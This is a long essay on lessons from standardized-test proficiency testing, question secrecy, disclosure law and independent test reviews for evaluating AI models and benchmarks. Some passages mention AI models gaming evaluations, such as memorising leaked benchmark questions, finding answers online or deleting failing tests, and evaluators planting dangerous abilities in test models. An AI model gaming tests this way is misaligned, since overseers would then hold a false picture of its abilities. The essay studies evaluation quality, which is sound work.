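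For the firearms section, the quality staff fire bullets from guns that the police were about to destroy, or from guns in the laboratory's own collection. They package the evidence the way the police would. If a case involves two guns, they can mark the bullets with an ultraviolet pen so they know later which gun fired each one. An examiner then compares the bullets under a microscope, and a second examiner checks the conclusion.

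*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reported on 51 such cases. The examiners never matched bullets from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they reported inconclusive evidence in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer. They did this for 31 percent of the true matches and 74 percent of the pairs from different guns.

The laboratory counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if the evidence justified it, and it had deliberately included some damaged bullets and guns that mark bullets poorly. That is reasonable, but under a rule that counts only wrong answers, an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" could get a perfect score. A suspect whose gun didn't fire the bullet would rather have the gun eliminated than get an inconclusive result. AI evaluators can also avoid errors by reporting that they found no conclusive evidence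 of danger, so a proficiency test for them should count how often they reach a conclusion as well as how often it is wrong.

### Joint tests by government AI institutes

The nearest thing to proficiency testing in AI is a series of joint exercises by government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all ran the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on some of the same public tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their scores, in percent:

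| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics) | SQuAD2.0 (reading) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The British and American margins of error were well under one point, so chance can't explain the gaps. On the mathematics test, the three institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of an answer and used different methods to extract the final number from it. After they fixed this, Singapore's score for the same model rose by more than six points.

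The reading scores, by contrast, differed because the American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. None of the institutes made a mistake, but with the median as X and σ = 2, the American result would get a z-score of 2.6 and the British one −2.1, and both would receive a warning.

In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It recommends always scoring answers in the same way but choosing the instructions to suit the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to find the instructions that produce its best performance. A proficiency test that rewarded agreement among evaluators would discourage this effort, so the organizer would have to either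 set the same instructions for everyone or give credit for the highest genuine score.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) uses a simpler check than the z-score. It flags a benchmark when different organizations' scores for the same model differ by more than 5 percent of the scale. This rule would flag the first set of mathematics scores and the reading scores, but not the corrected mathematics scores. A flag gives readers a reason to look for differences in method without implying that anyone is incompetent.

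The later exercises were less like proficiency tests. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, explain that half of this exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For example, an agent might have to post messages from a file, one of which contained a password. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other participants mostly translated tasks and judged whether the agents had behaved safely. France and Korea also ran their own variations.

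The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the tests in the cybersecurity half. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that in all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya went from judging answers to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. A proficiency test requires every participant to do the measurement itself. These exercises have developed better methods, but they can't show whether a given institute is a competent evaluator.

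The Singaporean and Korean institutes have since tested AI agents for data leaks together, using 12 routine office tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives results from both setups. Since each institute had developed its own scenarios, tools and scoring criteria, a difference between their results wouldn't show which had tested better.

### A reference sample for AI

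New York's program once sent laboratories goat's blood containing lead, which the US standards agency NIST was preparing to sell as a reference material. A reference sample has to be the same for every participant, and the organizer has to know the right answer. Three kinds of reference sample seem possible for AI.

| What each evaluator receives | How the organizer knows the answer | What it tests |
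|---|---|---|
| Recordings of AI agents at work | Experts have agreed on a verdict for each | Grading |
| A frozen copy of an open model, with fixed questions and settings | Several careful teams have run it many times | Running a standard test |
| Several models, some with a planted dangerous ability | The organizer planted it | Finding dangers without a list |

Recordings are the easiest proficiency-test items to make. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic graders on the same 2,160 recorded attempts at customer-service tasks. The benchmark's own scoring and an AI judge agreed on only 56.2 percent of them, where random guessing between two equally likely verdicts would produce 50 percent agreement. Yet the AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it graded the same recording twice. Consistency alone is therefore a poor sign of accuracy.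 The study also used human verdicts as a reference.

Testing evaluators on models with planted abilities, suggested earlier as a kind of back-check, would measure what relying parties care about most. The test set must also include harmless models, because otherwise an evaluator could catch every planted ability by calling every model dangerous. But organizers would probably use smaller models than the advanced systems that worry people, and an evaluator who does well on smaller models might still struggle with the most advanced ones.

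Sending any of these samples blind would be difficult. An evaluator would recognize a well-known open model. A doctored model might go unnoticed among the pre-release versions an AI company sends for testing, but it would use up some of the evaluator's scarce time, and nobody could use it again once the answer leaked.

### An auditor of auditors

AI evaluation has no accreditation system yet, although California plans a registry of AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up a program with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties, much like a laboratory's scope. They also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for published studies of how good audits are. Their "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit created by policymakers, would sit above this.

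Its model, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, avoids the accreditor's usual conflict of interest because most of its money comes from mandatory fees on listed companies and brokers rather than from the accounting firms it inspects. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check the files to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. They don't redo the audit, so they would probably not notice if an auditor had convincingly faked the evidence.

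Known samples have also been a problem for the board. The accounting firm KPMG hired some of the board's former staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG then reviewed those audits and altered its records of them. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty to settle charges over this and over cheating by its staff in training exams.

An AI evaluator that does three audits a year could prepare all three for inspection, so it wouldn't need a stolen list of which ones will be inspected. Everybody would benefit if it prepared by working more carefully on each audit. To stop evaluators from improving only the test records, the oversight body could collect a sealed copy of them on the day each audit ends and decide later which copies to open.

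## Secrecy and disclosure of test questions

Opening an evaluator's records lets others check its work, but it can also ruin a test the evaluator wants to reuse. People have to read a question to tell whether it is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong. But if test takers have seen the question beforehand, their answers partly reflect memory. Publishers of American admissions tests have faced this conflict for decades. The College Board, a nonprofit, owns the SAT, a test for college applicants. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) long produced the SAT for the College Board and also runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for graduate school applicants.

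### How publishers reuse questions

A publisher stores its questions, or test items, in an item bank with statistics on each one. It gets the statistics by pretesting, which means including new questions in a real test without counting them towards anyone's score. If strong students get a question wrong as often as weak ones do, it is probably faulty and the publisher drops it. Because this process is expensive, publishers use the remaining questions more than once. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls. v. Mikaelian*, a 1983 case, up to half of the questions on the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) appeared in more than one version of the test.

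Reused questions also let a publisher compare students who took different versions, or forms, of a test. For example, the spring and autumn forms might have 60 questions each, 20 of which appear on both.

| Average number correct | Spring students | Autumn students |
|---|---|---|
| 20 common questions | 12 | 13 |
| All 60 questions on their form | 40 | 38 |

The autumn students got one more common question right on average, so they seem slightly more able. The common questions are a third of the form, so these students would probably have averaged three more than the spring students on the whole spring form, or 43. They averaged only 38 on their own form, so that form must be about five questions harder, and the publisher adds five to every autumn score. This is a simple version of common-item equating. Methods used in practice also allow for differences in how widely scores are spread.

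Now suppose the common questions leak, and the autumn students average 15 on them instead of 13. Their average on the whole form rises to 40, but the same calculation predicts that they would average 49 on the spring form, so the publisher adds nine points to every autumn score. Even a student who never saw the leaked questions gets four points too many. To reduce this risk, publishers limit how often each question appears.

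### New York's truth-in-testing law

Until 1979, students who took these tests normally received only their scores. That year, after lobbying by consumer and civil-rights groups, New York passed a truth-in-testing law. It required publishers to file the scored questions and official answers with the state within 30 days of releasing the results, and to let students buy copies of the questions and their own answers. The filed tests became public records. Publishers also had to file their research on the tests, but they could keep unscored questions secret so that pretesting could continue.

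The publishers predicted higher costs and fewer tests. According to JTA's *New York State Law to Benefit College Bound Jewish Students*, the College Board announced that it would cancel nine of its 14 achievement tests in New York, including one in Hebrew, because it couldn't prepare enough new examinations. The state eventually accepted disclosure of only a sample of each subject test.

For the SAT, the cost of disclosure was bearable. Education Week (1990) reported that the College Board put the cost of replacing a disclosed form at over $300,000. That is about a dollar per student if 300,000 students take the form, as they did on one date in 1982, but about $300 per student if only 1,000 take it. Publishers could also recover some of the money by selling old tests. FairTest's *Exam Makers Sue To Dismantle Truth-In-Testing* says they made millions this way and followed the disclosure rules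 nationwide, although only New York required it. FairTest campaigns against the misuse of standardized tests, so it had reason to stress how well publishers coped. California passed a narrower law in 1981, and Education Week (1981) reported that 22 states had considered one.

The prediction about test dates came true, partly because the publishers themselves offered fewer dates in New York during the 1980s while adding dates elsewhere. In *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki*, federal judge McCurn (1995) recorded their warning that they would cancel 13 more New York dates in a single year unless he stopped the state from enforcing the law. New York replied that the same number of students would take the tests however many dates were offered.

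The judge also heard evidence on whether a publisher could safely reuse disclosed questions. If thousands were public, students might find it easier to learn the subject than to memorize them all. But the only study was of an English test for foreigners, and even the state's expert wouldn't recommend reuse without more research. The state blamed the lack of research on the publishers, who controlled the questions and data. McCurn granted a preliminary injunction against the disclosure rules. The legislature later required only some forms to be public. The version of the law in the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents* requires the College Board to disclose four SAT forms in a year with seven or more regular test dates, and three in a year with four to six.

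The medical colleges' association, which owns the MCAT, had sued as soon as the law passed, arguing that forcing it to publish its questions violated federal copyright law. McCurn agreed in 1990. In *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed his ruling because the two sides still disagreed about how much disclosure would harm the test. The court thought it reasonable, given the law's aims, to expect "some accommodation" from the association. It kept the law from applying to the MCAT while the case continued. The statute now requires the association to file one form every four years.

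### The pyramid question

Disclosure soon revealed a mistake. In October 1980, 830,000 students took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT. One question showed two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base, and asked how many faces would be exposed if someone joined them at a matching triangular face. The official answer was seven, because the pyramids have nine faces in total and joining them hides two.

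Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, had answered five. He saw his answers because ETS was disclosing them for the first time, and TIME's *Crumbling the Pyramids* says he built a model to prove his case. Joining the pyramids hides the two matching triangles and puts two other faces of one pyramid in the same plane as two faces of the other. Each of these pairs becomes a single flat face, so the combined solid has five faces. ETS raised almost 250,000 scores, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*. A Harvard graduate student then proved that a third answer was also correct, but ETS refused to give credit for it.

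ETS could not have found the error by analyzing scores. In an ETS study, *Pyramid Power*, Wainer (1981) examined the answers of nearly all the students and found no sign that the official answer was wrong. Presumably most strong students had made the same mistake as the question's writers, so the question looked statistically sound. In May 1982 three New York students separately found that the correct answer to an SAT question wasn't among the choices. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) reports that the College Board rescored the mathematics section without that question.

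These cases are the best argument for disclosure. The publishers had experts and extensive data, but the errors became known because outsiders could argue about the questions.

### Memorized and leaked questions

In November 1993 ETS introduced a computerized GRE that gave harder questions to students who were doing well. Students could take it on almost any day, so ETS drew each student's questions from a large pool. The Dartmouth's *New computerized test may be tougher* (1993) pointed out that students could no longer challenge an answer, because ETS wasn't releasing scored tests in this format.

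Kaplan, a test-preparation company, showed that the pool was too small. Motz (1997), the judge in the lawsuit that followed (*Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*), describes how 22 Kaplan employees took the test in the second half of 1994. Kaplan used what they remembered to compile about 200 questions then in use, and sent these to ETS. In May, ETS had assured a New York Senate committee that it used many pools at once, but it had used one pool for nearly a year before switching to another.

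A simple model shows why this made memorizing so effective. Suppose each student gets 50 questions drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. Twenty people who remember everything will together see about 64 percent of the pool (1 − 0.95²⁰), so the next student will know roughly 32 of her 50 questions in advance. If ETS assigns students at random to five such pools, she will know only about nine. Adaptive tests are easier to compromise than this model suggests, because strong students tend to get the same hard questions.

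In December ETS suspended the computerized test for a week and sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. From January 1995 it offered the test on fewer days and rotated its question pools. Motz thought nobody could reasonably have objected if Kaplan had simply told ETS about the problem. But Kaplan had also publicized it, apparently exaggerated how easy the copying was, and may have wanted to delay a test for which it had no good course to sell. He left these questions for a trial, which never took place. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorize ETS questions again. Whatever its motives, Kaplan had correctly shown that ETS's public assurance was wrong.

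The SAT had a similar weakness, because the College Board routinely reused American forms overseas. In 2016 Reuters identified eight occasions since late 2013 when SAT material had circulated online before a test in Asia, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *College Board Scrutinized for Security Breaches on SAT Test in Asia*. According to an internal College Board presentation, half of the SATs in its inventory had leaked in whole or in part by June 2013. Reuters reported that using each form only once could have more than doubled the test fee, which was up to $54.50. In August 2016 someone also leaked hundreds of questions meant for future tests, as THE Journal's *Massive Breach Exposes Hundreds of Questions for Future SAT Exams* (2016) describes. The College Board withdrew the affected forms.

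The SAT has been digital everywhere since 2024. Each section has two parts, and the difficulty of the second depends on how well the student did on the first. Students in the same room get different sets of questions, which makes a leaked set less useful. But they don't get their own questions back afterwards, and the College Board publishes practice tests instead. Under New York's law as it stood in April 2025, the number of SAT forms the College Board must disclose depends on the number of "regular" test dates, meaning paper-and-pencil ones. Read literally, the law doesn't require the College Board to disclose any forms of a digital SAT. The digital format may well have made cheating harder, but a student like Lowen would now have to dispute a question from memory.

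### AI models that have seen the test

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks for comparing models. If its questions are public, they are likely to end up in the huge collections of text that developers train models on. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, notes that researchers can sometimes detect this contamination afterwards but can't undo it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a preprint from November 2026, gives unusually direct evidence that test questions leak into training data. The researchers tested four public base models, which have been trained on text but not yet turned into assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers, and even copied a misspelling, "examble". It reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval,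 a set of programming problems, with the official solutions, and 80 percent of a school mathematics test. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval and under 1 percent of the mathematics test.

When the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong, ERNIE's average score on 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. This adjustment is harsh because the model might have solved many of those questions without seeing them first, so its real ability probably lies between the two scores. The test can also miss contamination, since a model can benefit from questions it has seen without reproducing them word for word.

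The evidence on finished assistants is more open to doubt. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task that involved harmonizing a melody in the style of Bach, it gave four vocal ranges that only the hidden grading tests mentioned. Vocal ranges are fairly conventional, so the model may have guessed them. But an automated judge found that the model stated such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with 1 for its predecessor.

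The same model solved 83.8 percent of 89 programming tasks, but only 68.0 percent after other researchers had changed the requirements or the starting code. It could have learned the original tasks, or the new ones could be harder. Equating would help distinguish these explanations. If models that can't have seen either version also lose about 16 points, the new tasks are probably harder. AI researchers can do this more easily than a test publisher can, because they can run a stored copy of an old model on both versions without the first run affecting the second.

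### Keeping AI test questions private

The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. *M-GATE* publishes a leaderboard and a few example questions but keeps the real ones private. Another option is staged release. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a benchmark whose questions stayed off the public web until its formal release, and checked for contamination by comparing models whose training data ended at different times. Researchers can also write new questions for each round. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) generated questions automatically, then hid one of the wrong options and asked three leading models to supply it. The models succeeded much less often than on existing benchmarks, which suggests they hadn't memorized the new questions but doesn't show that the questions are good.

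Secrecy is harder to keep in AI than in admissions testing. Kaplan needed 22 people to collect 200 questions from memory, but an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's computers gives the developer the exact text of every question. The questions are no longer private after that first use. The developer can log them all, have experts work out the answers, and train its next model on the result. It could also train on the questions unintentionally, if staff later reuse the logs as training data. The same few developers also return every few months, whereas admissions tests have new students each time.

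An evaluator can ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions, but usually can't check that the developer complies. Running the model on computers that the developer doesn't control avoids the problem, though few developers would hand over their most valuable models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) mentions having a trusted third party run private tests, but favors publishing questions in a form that models can't learn from. An evaluator can also hold some questions back and use them only once, when a result is especially important.

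Retiring and publishing old questions on a schedule would let outsiders check them, as New York's compromise did. It could also measure contamination. Suppose an evaluator has 400 private questions and publishes 200 of them, chosen at random. A year later, a new model gets 80 percent of the published questions right and 65 percent of the others. Because the split was random, the two halves should be about equally hard, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 9 points. If the developer had also logged the private half during earlier tests, the gap would understate the contamination.

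Replacing questions costs more per test-taker in AI evaluation than for the SAT. If a new set of expert questions costs $300,000 and evaluators use it on 50 models, that is $6,000 a model, compared with a dollar a student for the SAT. Like the publisher of the Hebrew test, AI evaluators have few test-takers over which to spread the cost, and they will be tempted to keep old questions in use for too long.

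A few trusted reviewers could sign a confidentiality agreement and read the questions that must stay secret. They could also look for faulty questions like those found in well-known coding benchmarks. Canada's AI safety institute favors "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold some questions, such as those about weapons, to prevent misuse and avoid contamination. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the Canadian institute's argument.

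But a handful of reviewers is much less likely to catch a faulty question than 830,000 students are. ETS's own experts missed the error in the pyramid question. Reviewers would be more likely to catch errors if they answered the questions before seeing the official answers, as Lowen did, and if someone other than the benchmark's publisher chose the reviewers.

Governments could insist on such reviews for any private benchmark they rely on. Daniel Mahoney, one of the appeal judges in the MCAT case, argued that New York could make a publisher give up some copyright protection in exchange for permission to offer its test in the state. A regulator that accepts a benchmark score as evidence of safety could likewise require the publisher to show reviewers its current questions and to publish each set after retiring it.

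## Professional standards and independent reviews of tests

Apart from disclosure laws like New York's, American test publishers face little direct regulation. A company can write a reading test, decide for itself that the test works, and sell it to schools with a manual describing its own research. No agency has to approve the test first. Publishers face two outside checks: a professional standard that courts and public agencies sometimes apply, and published reviews by experts.

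### A standard without an enforcer

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* covers tests used in schools, workplaces and clinics. Three associations own it jointly: the American Psychological Association, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). They have published joint editions since 1966, most recently in 2014. NCME's *Testing Standards* explains that the associations appoint a committee of scholars to write each edition, and that each association's governing body must approve it. Income from sales goes into a restricted fund for future revisions.

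Publishers therefore don't control the money, but people who work for them have a good deal of influence. NBME (2024) announced that a co-chair of the current revision is a senior vice president at the National Board of Medical Examiners, a nonprofit that produces licensing exams for doctors. NCME's *Moving Measurement Forward* (2026) lists a president from the College Board and a president-elect from ETS. Many of the people who know most about testing work for test makers, so it would be hard to write a competent standard without them. But they may prefer requirements that their employers already meet.

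The central idea in the Standards is validity, which the 2014 edition defines as how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. According to its chapter *Validity*, it is incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test", because the same scores can be good evidence for one decision and poor evidence for another.

Suppose a school uses a mathematics test to decide which students may take an advanced course. According to the chapter, the school might need evidence for all of these claims:

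1. The course requires certain skills.
2. The test covers those skills.
3. Students would get similar scores on a different set of suitable questions.
4. Irrelevant abilities, such as writing, don't unduly affect the scores.
5. Someone can measure success in the course properly.
6. Students with high scores do better in the course.

Strong evidence for one claim doesn't make up for missing evidence for another. If the district later uses the same scores to judge teachers, it needs new evidence, because a score can predict how a student will do next year without showing how well her teacher taught her. Under the Standards, the publisher is responsible for providing evidence for the uses it intends, and the district for any other uses it makes of the scores.

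Critics object that this definition combines two questions, what a score means and whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. A test might measure mathematics very well even if a district misuses the results. Shepard (2016) defends the definition, arguing that people design tests for particular uses, so research has to examine whether the tests are adequate for those uses. The critics have a point that a district's misuse is not a flaw in the test, but Shepard's view seems more helpful to a buyer, who has a particular decision to make.

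Under the Standards, publishers should also report a test's reliability, meaning how consistent its scores are. If scores have a standard deviation of 100 and a reliability of r, the typical error in one student's score is 100 × √(1 − r). At a reliability of 0.91, which most publishers would be pleased with, the typical error is 30 points. A student who would average 520 over many versions of the test will score below a pass mark of 500 about one time in four.

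Fairness has had its own chapter in the professional standards since 2014, and it is closely related to validity. A mathematics test full of long word problems partly measures how well students read English, and a hiring test with harder vocabulary than the job requires can exclude capable people.

### How courts and agencies use the Standards

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the US Supreme Court examined tests that a North Carolina paper mill used to choose workers for better-paid jobs. Shortly before trial, the company had an expert compare its employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had based their rankings on. The study had also looked mainly at experienced white workers in senior jobs, so it did not show that the tests were valid for new applicants, many of them Black,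 who were seeking different jobs. The Court relied on federal guidelines that drew on psychologists' professional standards.

Agencies have adopted the Standards too. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) is part of the state's manual for selecting employees. But a court applies the Standards only after someone sues, and it can decide how much weight to give them. In 2000 a federal judge upheld Texas's high school graduation test even though expert witnesses had argued that the state was using it in ways the profession didn't support.

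The Standards are also slow to change. AERA named the committee for the current revision in June 2024. In April 2026 the committee was still asking for comments on what AERA called major changes to the chapters on psychological, workplace and educational testing. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents asked for guidance on AI and automation. The 2014 edition had already noted that test users need to examine automated essay scoring, while its makers want to keep their algorithms secret. Schools have had to choose such products for more than a decade without a newer edition.

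### Volunteers who review tests

Oscar Buros, a professor at Rutgers University, started publishing independent reviews of tests in 1938. Time reported that schools and colleges could choose from more than 4,000 standardized tests, and that Buros suspected nine in ten were unreliable. He recruited 133 experts to assess them for the first *Mental Measurements Yearbook*. One personality test asked students whether their school was run like a prison, and *About Oscar Buros*, published by the Buros Center for Testing, quotes a reviewer who doubted that high-school students would dare to answer honestly. Buros went ahead with the yearbook even though publishers who saw advance copies begged him "in the name of common decency" to stop the presses, according to a newspaper report reproduced by the Buros Center for Testing.

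The nonprofit Buros Center for Testing has published reviews of more than 7,500 tests and revisions. Most tests get two reviews by volunteer specialists. Readers pay for the reviews, mainly through library subscriptions or at $15 per test online, according to the center's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The center also earns money as a consultant to testing programs and offers some of them accreditation, which they can advertise. It doesn't accredit the commercial tests it reviews in its yearbook, so their publishers can't buy accreditation to offset a bad review.

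Buros Center for Testing's *Reviewers Guide for the Mental Measurements Yearbook Series* tells reviewers to use criteria such as those in the Standards and to request a different test if they have a conflict of interest. Assistants check each factual statement against the publisher's materials. Publishers may ask to see a review in advance, but the center's *Editorial Policy* invites them to correct facts, not to approve opinions. The center admits that publishers have caught a few serious errors this way. With permission, publishers can quote up to 50 words of a review in advertising if the quotation fits the reviewer's overall verdict.

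The biggest weakness is that publishers supply the tests. If a manual lacks important data, the reviewer should say so. But if it has hardly any technical data, the test doesn't qualify for review, and if the publisher sends nothing, the center can't review it. A publisher with a bad test is therefore better off withholding everything than withholding one embarrassing study. Young (2022), in *Buros Center for Testing*, notes that every yearbook lists a significant number of tests that the center asked for but didn't review. He quotes advice from 1999 that buyers should be extremely cautious about a test more than two or three years old whose publisher can't produce a review. This advice is sensible, but it gives buyers little help with new tests.

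The center also reviews only commercially available tests, so the yearbook generally excludes statewide school tests and professional licensing exams, which can determine whether someone graduates or may practice a profession. The owners of these tests can apply for an audit instead, but they are not required to.

### Dutch ratings and their effect

COTAN, a committee of the Dutch psychologists' association, grades tests separately on seven criteria as "insufficient", "sufficient" or "good".

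| Criterion | What the raters ask |
|---|---|
| Theoretical basis | Does the publisher explain what the test measures and why it was built this way? |
| Test materials | Are the questions, instructions and scoring rules clear? |
| Manual | Can users find what they need to interpret the scores? |
| Norms | Did the publisher test a suitable group for comparison, recently enough? |
| Reliability | Are the scores consistent enough for the decisions people will make with them? |
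| Construct validity | Does the evidence show that the test measures what the publisher claims? |
| Criterion validity | Do the scores predict relevant outcomes, such as success in a job? |

For important decisions about individuals, the raters treat a reliability below 0.80 as insufficient and one of 0.90 or more as good. They mark norms as outdated after 15 years and unusable after 20. If a publisher has done no research on whether a test's scores predict anything, the raters grade the test "insufficient" for criterion validity.

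In 2010, Arne Evers and colleagues reviewed almost 30 years of COTAN's ratings and concluded that the quality of Dutch tests was gradually improving. COTAN may have contributed to this, because it publishes its criteria and publishers know how to get a better grade. But research methods and computers also improved over those decades, so it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone how much of the improvement COTAN caused. Buros hoped his reviews would spur publishers to improve their tests and manuals, and the Dutch record makes it more plausible that reviews can do this, though it doesn't prove it.

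Even a well-reviewed test can produce wrong scores. In *Errors in Standardized Tests* (2003), Kathleen Rhoades and George Madaus collected mistakes by testing companies and found that outsiders had often discovered them. In 2000, for example, a contractor's scoring error gave failing scores to about 8,000 Minnesota students who had passed a mathematics test. One student's father insisted on seeing her answers and found that the contractor had marked correct ones wrong. Expert reviewers would probably have missed this error because they examine a test's design and research. Test takers also need a way to check their own results, as Daniel Lowen did with the pyramid question.

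### Do AI benchmarks measure what they claim?

Most AI benchmarks have no manual and no equivalent of a Buros review. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts assess 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Many also used whatever questions were easy to obtain. If a benchmark's problems come from a school competition that bans calculators, for instance, the numbers will be easy to work with by hand, so a good score is little evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers.

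Bean and colleagues worked from published papers, much as Buros reviewers work from manuals, and didn't rerun the benchmarks. They covered only benchmarks that leading conferences had accepted, so benchmarks that companies announce in blog posts may well be worse.

A close examination of one benchmark's questions can reveal different faults. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real bug report and has to fix the code, and hidden tests then check the fix. OpenAI had developers screen the problems in 2024, and published 500 of the sounder ones as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it announced the results of a new audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading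 models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

The 59.4 percent is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI looked only at problems that models tended to get wrong. That was a good way to find tests that were too strict, but it couldn't reveal tests that accepted bad repairs. The two faults OpenAI reported also make each other worse. A model that has memorized the official repair can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions, so a very high score may reflect memorization rather than skill.

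OpenAI sells coding models, so it has a reason to criticize any benchmark on which its competitors do well. Its findings could still be right, and others can check them because the benchmark's problems are public. But OpenAI had also organized the first screening, which evidently missed many faults. Epoch AI, which rates the quality of benchmarks, gave a second opinion in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), where it called this one "Flawed". That rating dates from September, two years after the benchmark appeared and half a year after OpenAI had given up on it.

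### Guidance for evaluators

The 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science applies some of the Standards' ideas to AI. It deals with method, unlike AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on independence. The guide tells evaluators to decide why they are testing, define the ability they want to measure, and explain how the chosen tasks relate to it. It also tells them to read some of the questions themselves where possible, and to consider whether a benchmark has become too easy to separate the best models.

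The guide warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to measure whatever a computer can score. In coding, for example, a program can check whether a bug fix passes its tests but is less able to judge whether another programmer could understand and maintain the code. Evaluators should also look for models that cheat, such as by finding the answers online or deleting a test that fails. In the Standards' terms, a score earned this way reflects something other than the ability the evaluator meant to measure.

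Another common mistake is to try many instructions on a set of questions and report the best score on those same questions. As with private testing on a leaderboard, some of the gain is luck. The guide suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions to find good instructions and saving the rest for the final score. On a 200-question benchmark, that might leave 50 questions, and a model that got half of them right would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. A small benchmark may therefore have too few questions both to find good instructions and to measure the final score. The guide says the proportions should depend on the number of questions.

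But its scope is narrow. It does not cover how to build a benchmark or interpret the results, although validity depends largely on interpretation. It also excludes tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, and refers readers elsewhere for the difficulties of testing agents. Some of the most important safety claims depend on these tests.

The US standards agency NIST has drafted a framework that starts from the user's purpose. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it helps organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital that wants an AI system to summarize patients' records could test it on that task and learn more than it would from a general ranking. But every organization would then design its own test, and few have anyone trained to do it.

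Like the Standards, such guidance has force only if someone with power refers to it. The international guide notes that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice already requires evidence that the results of model evaluations are valid and reproducible. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors protect validity and let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, much as Buros lets test publishers do.

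A review service for AI benchmarks could start with the few that companies and regulators cite most. Reviewers could assess a public benchmark even if its maker didn't respond. They could state which uses the evidence supports, for example comparing coding assistants but not judging whether a model could attack a bank. They would have to publish much faster than a yearbook that appears about every three years, and each rating would need an expiry date, as COTAN's norms have, but within months.

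## Who pays, admits and restricts AI evaluators in 2026

A well-designed test does little good if the evaluator can't report a bad result. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced work with six outside evaluators. Anthropic is using METR, SecureBio and Faculty, which is Accenture's specialist AI business. OpenAI also chose METR, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside a model while it works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tests models with the companies' consent.

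| Evaluator | Who pays? | Who chooses? | Who sets the scope? | What limits access and publication? | Who checks the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic | Broad agreement covering risks, incidents and practices | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | No regulator; uses the AEF-1 standard |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Agreed: tests of models and safeguards | Weaker rights than METR's | No regulator |
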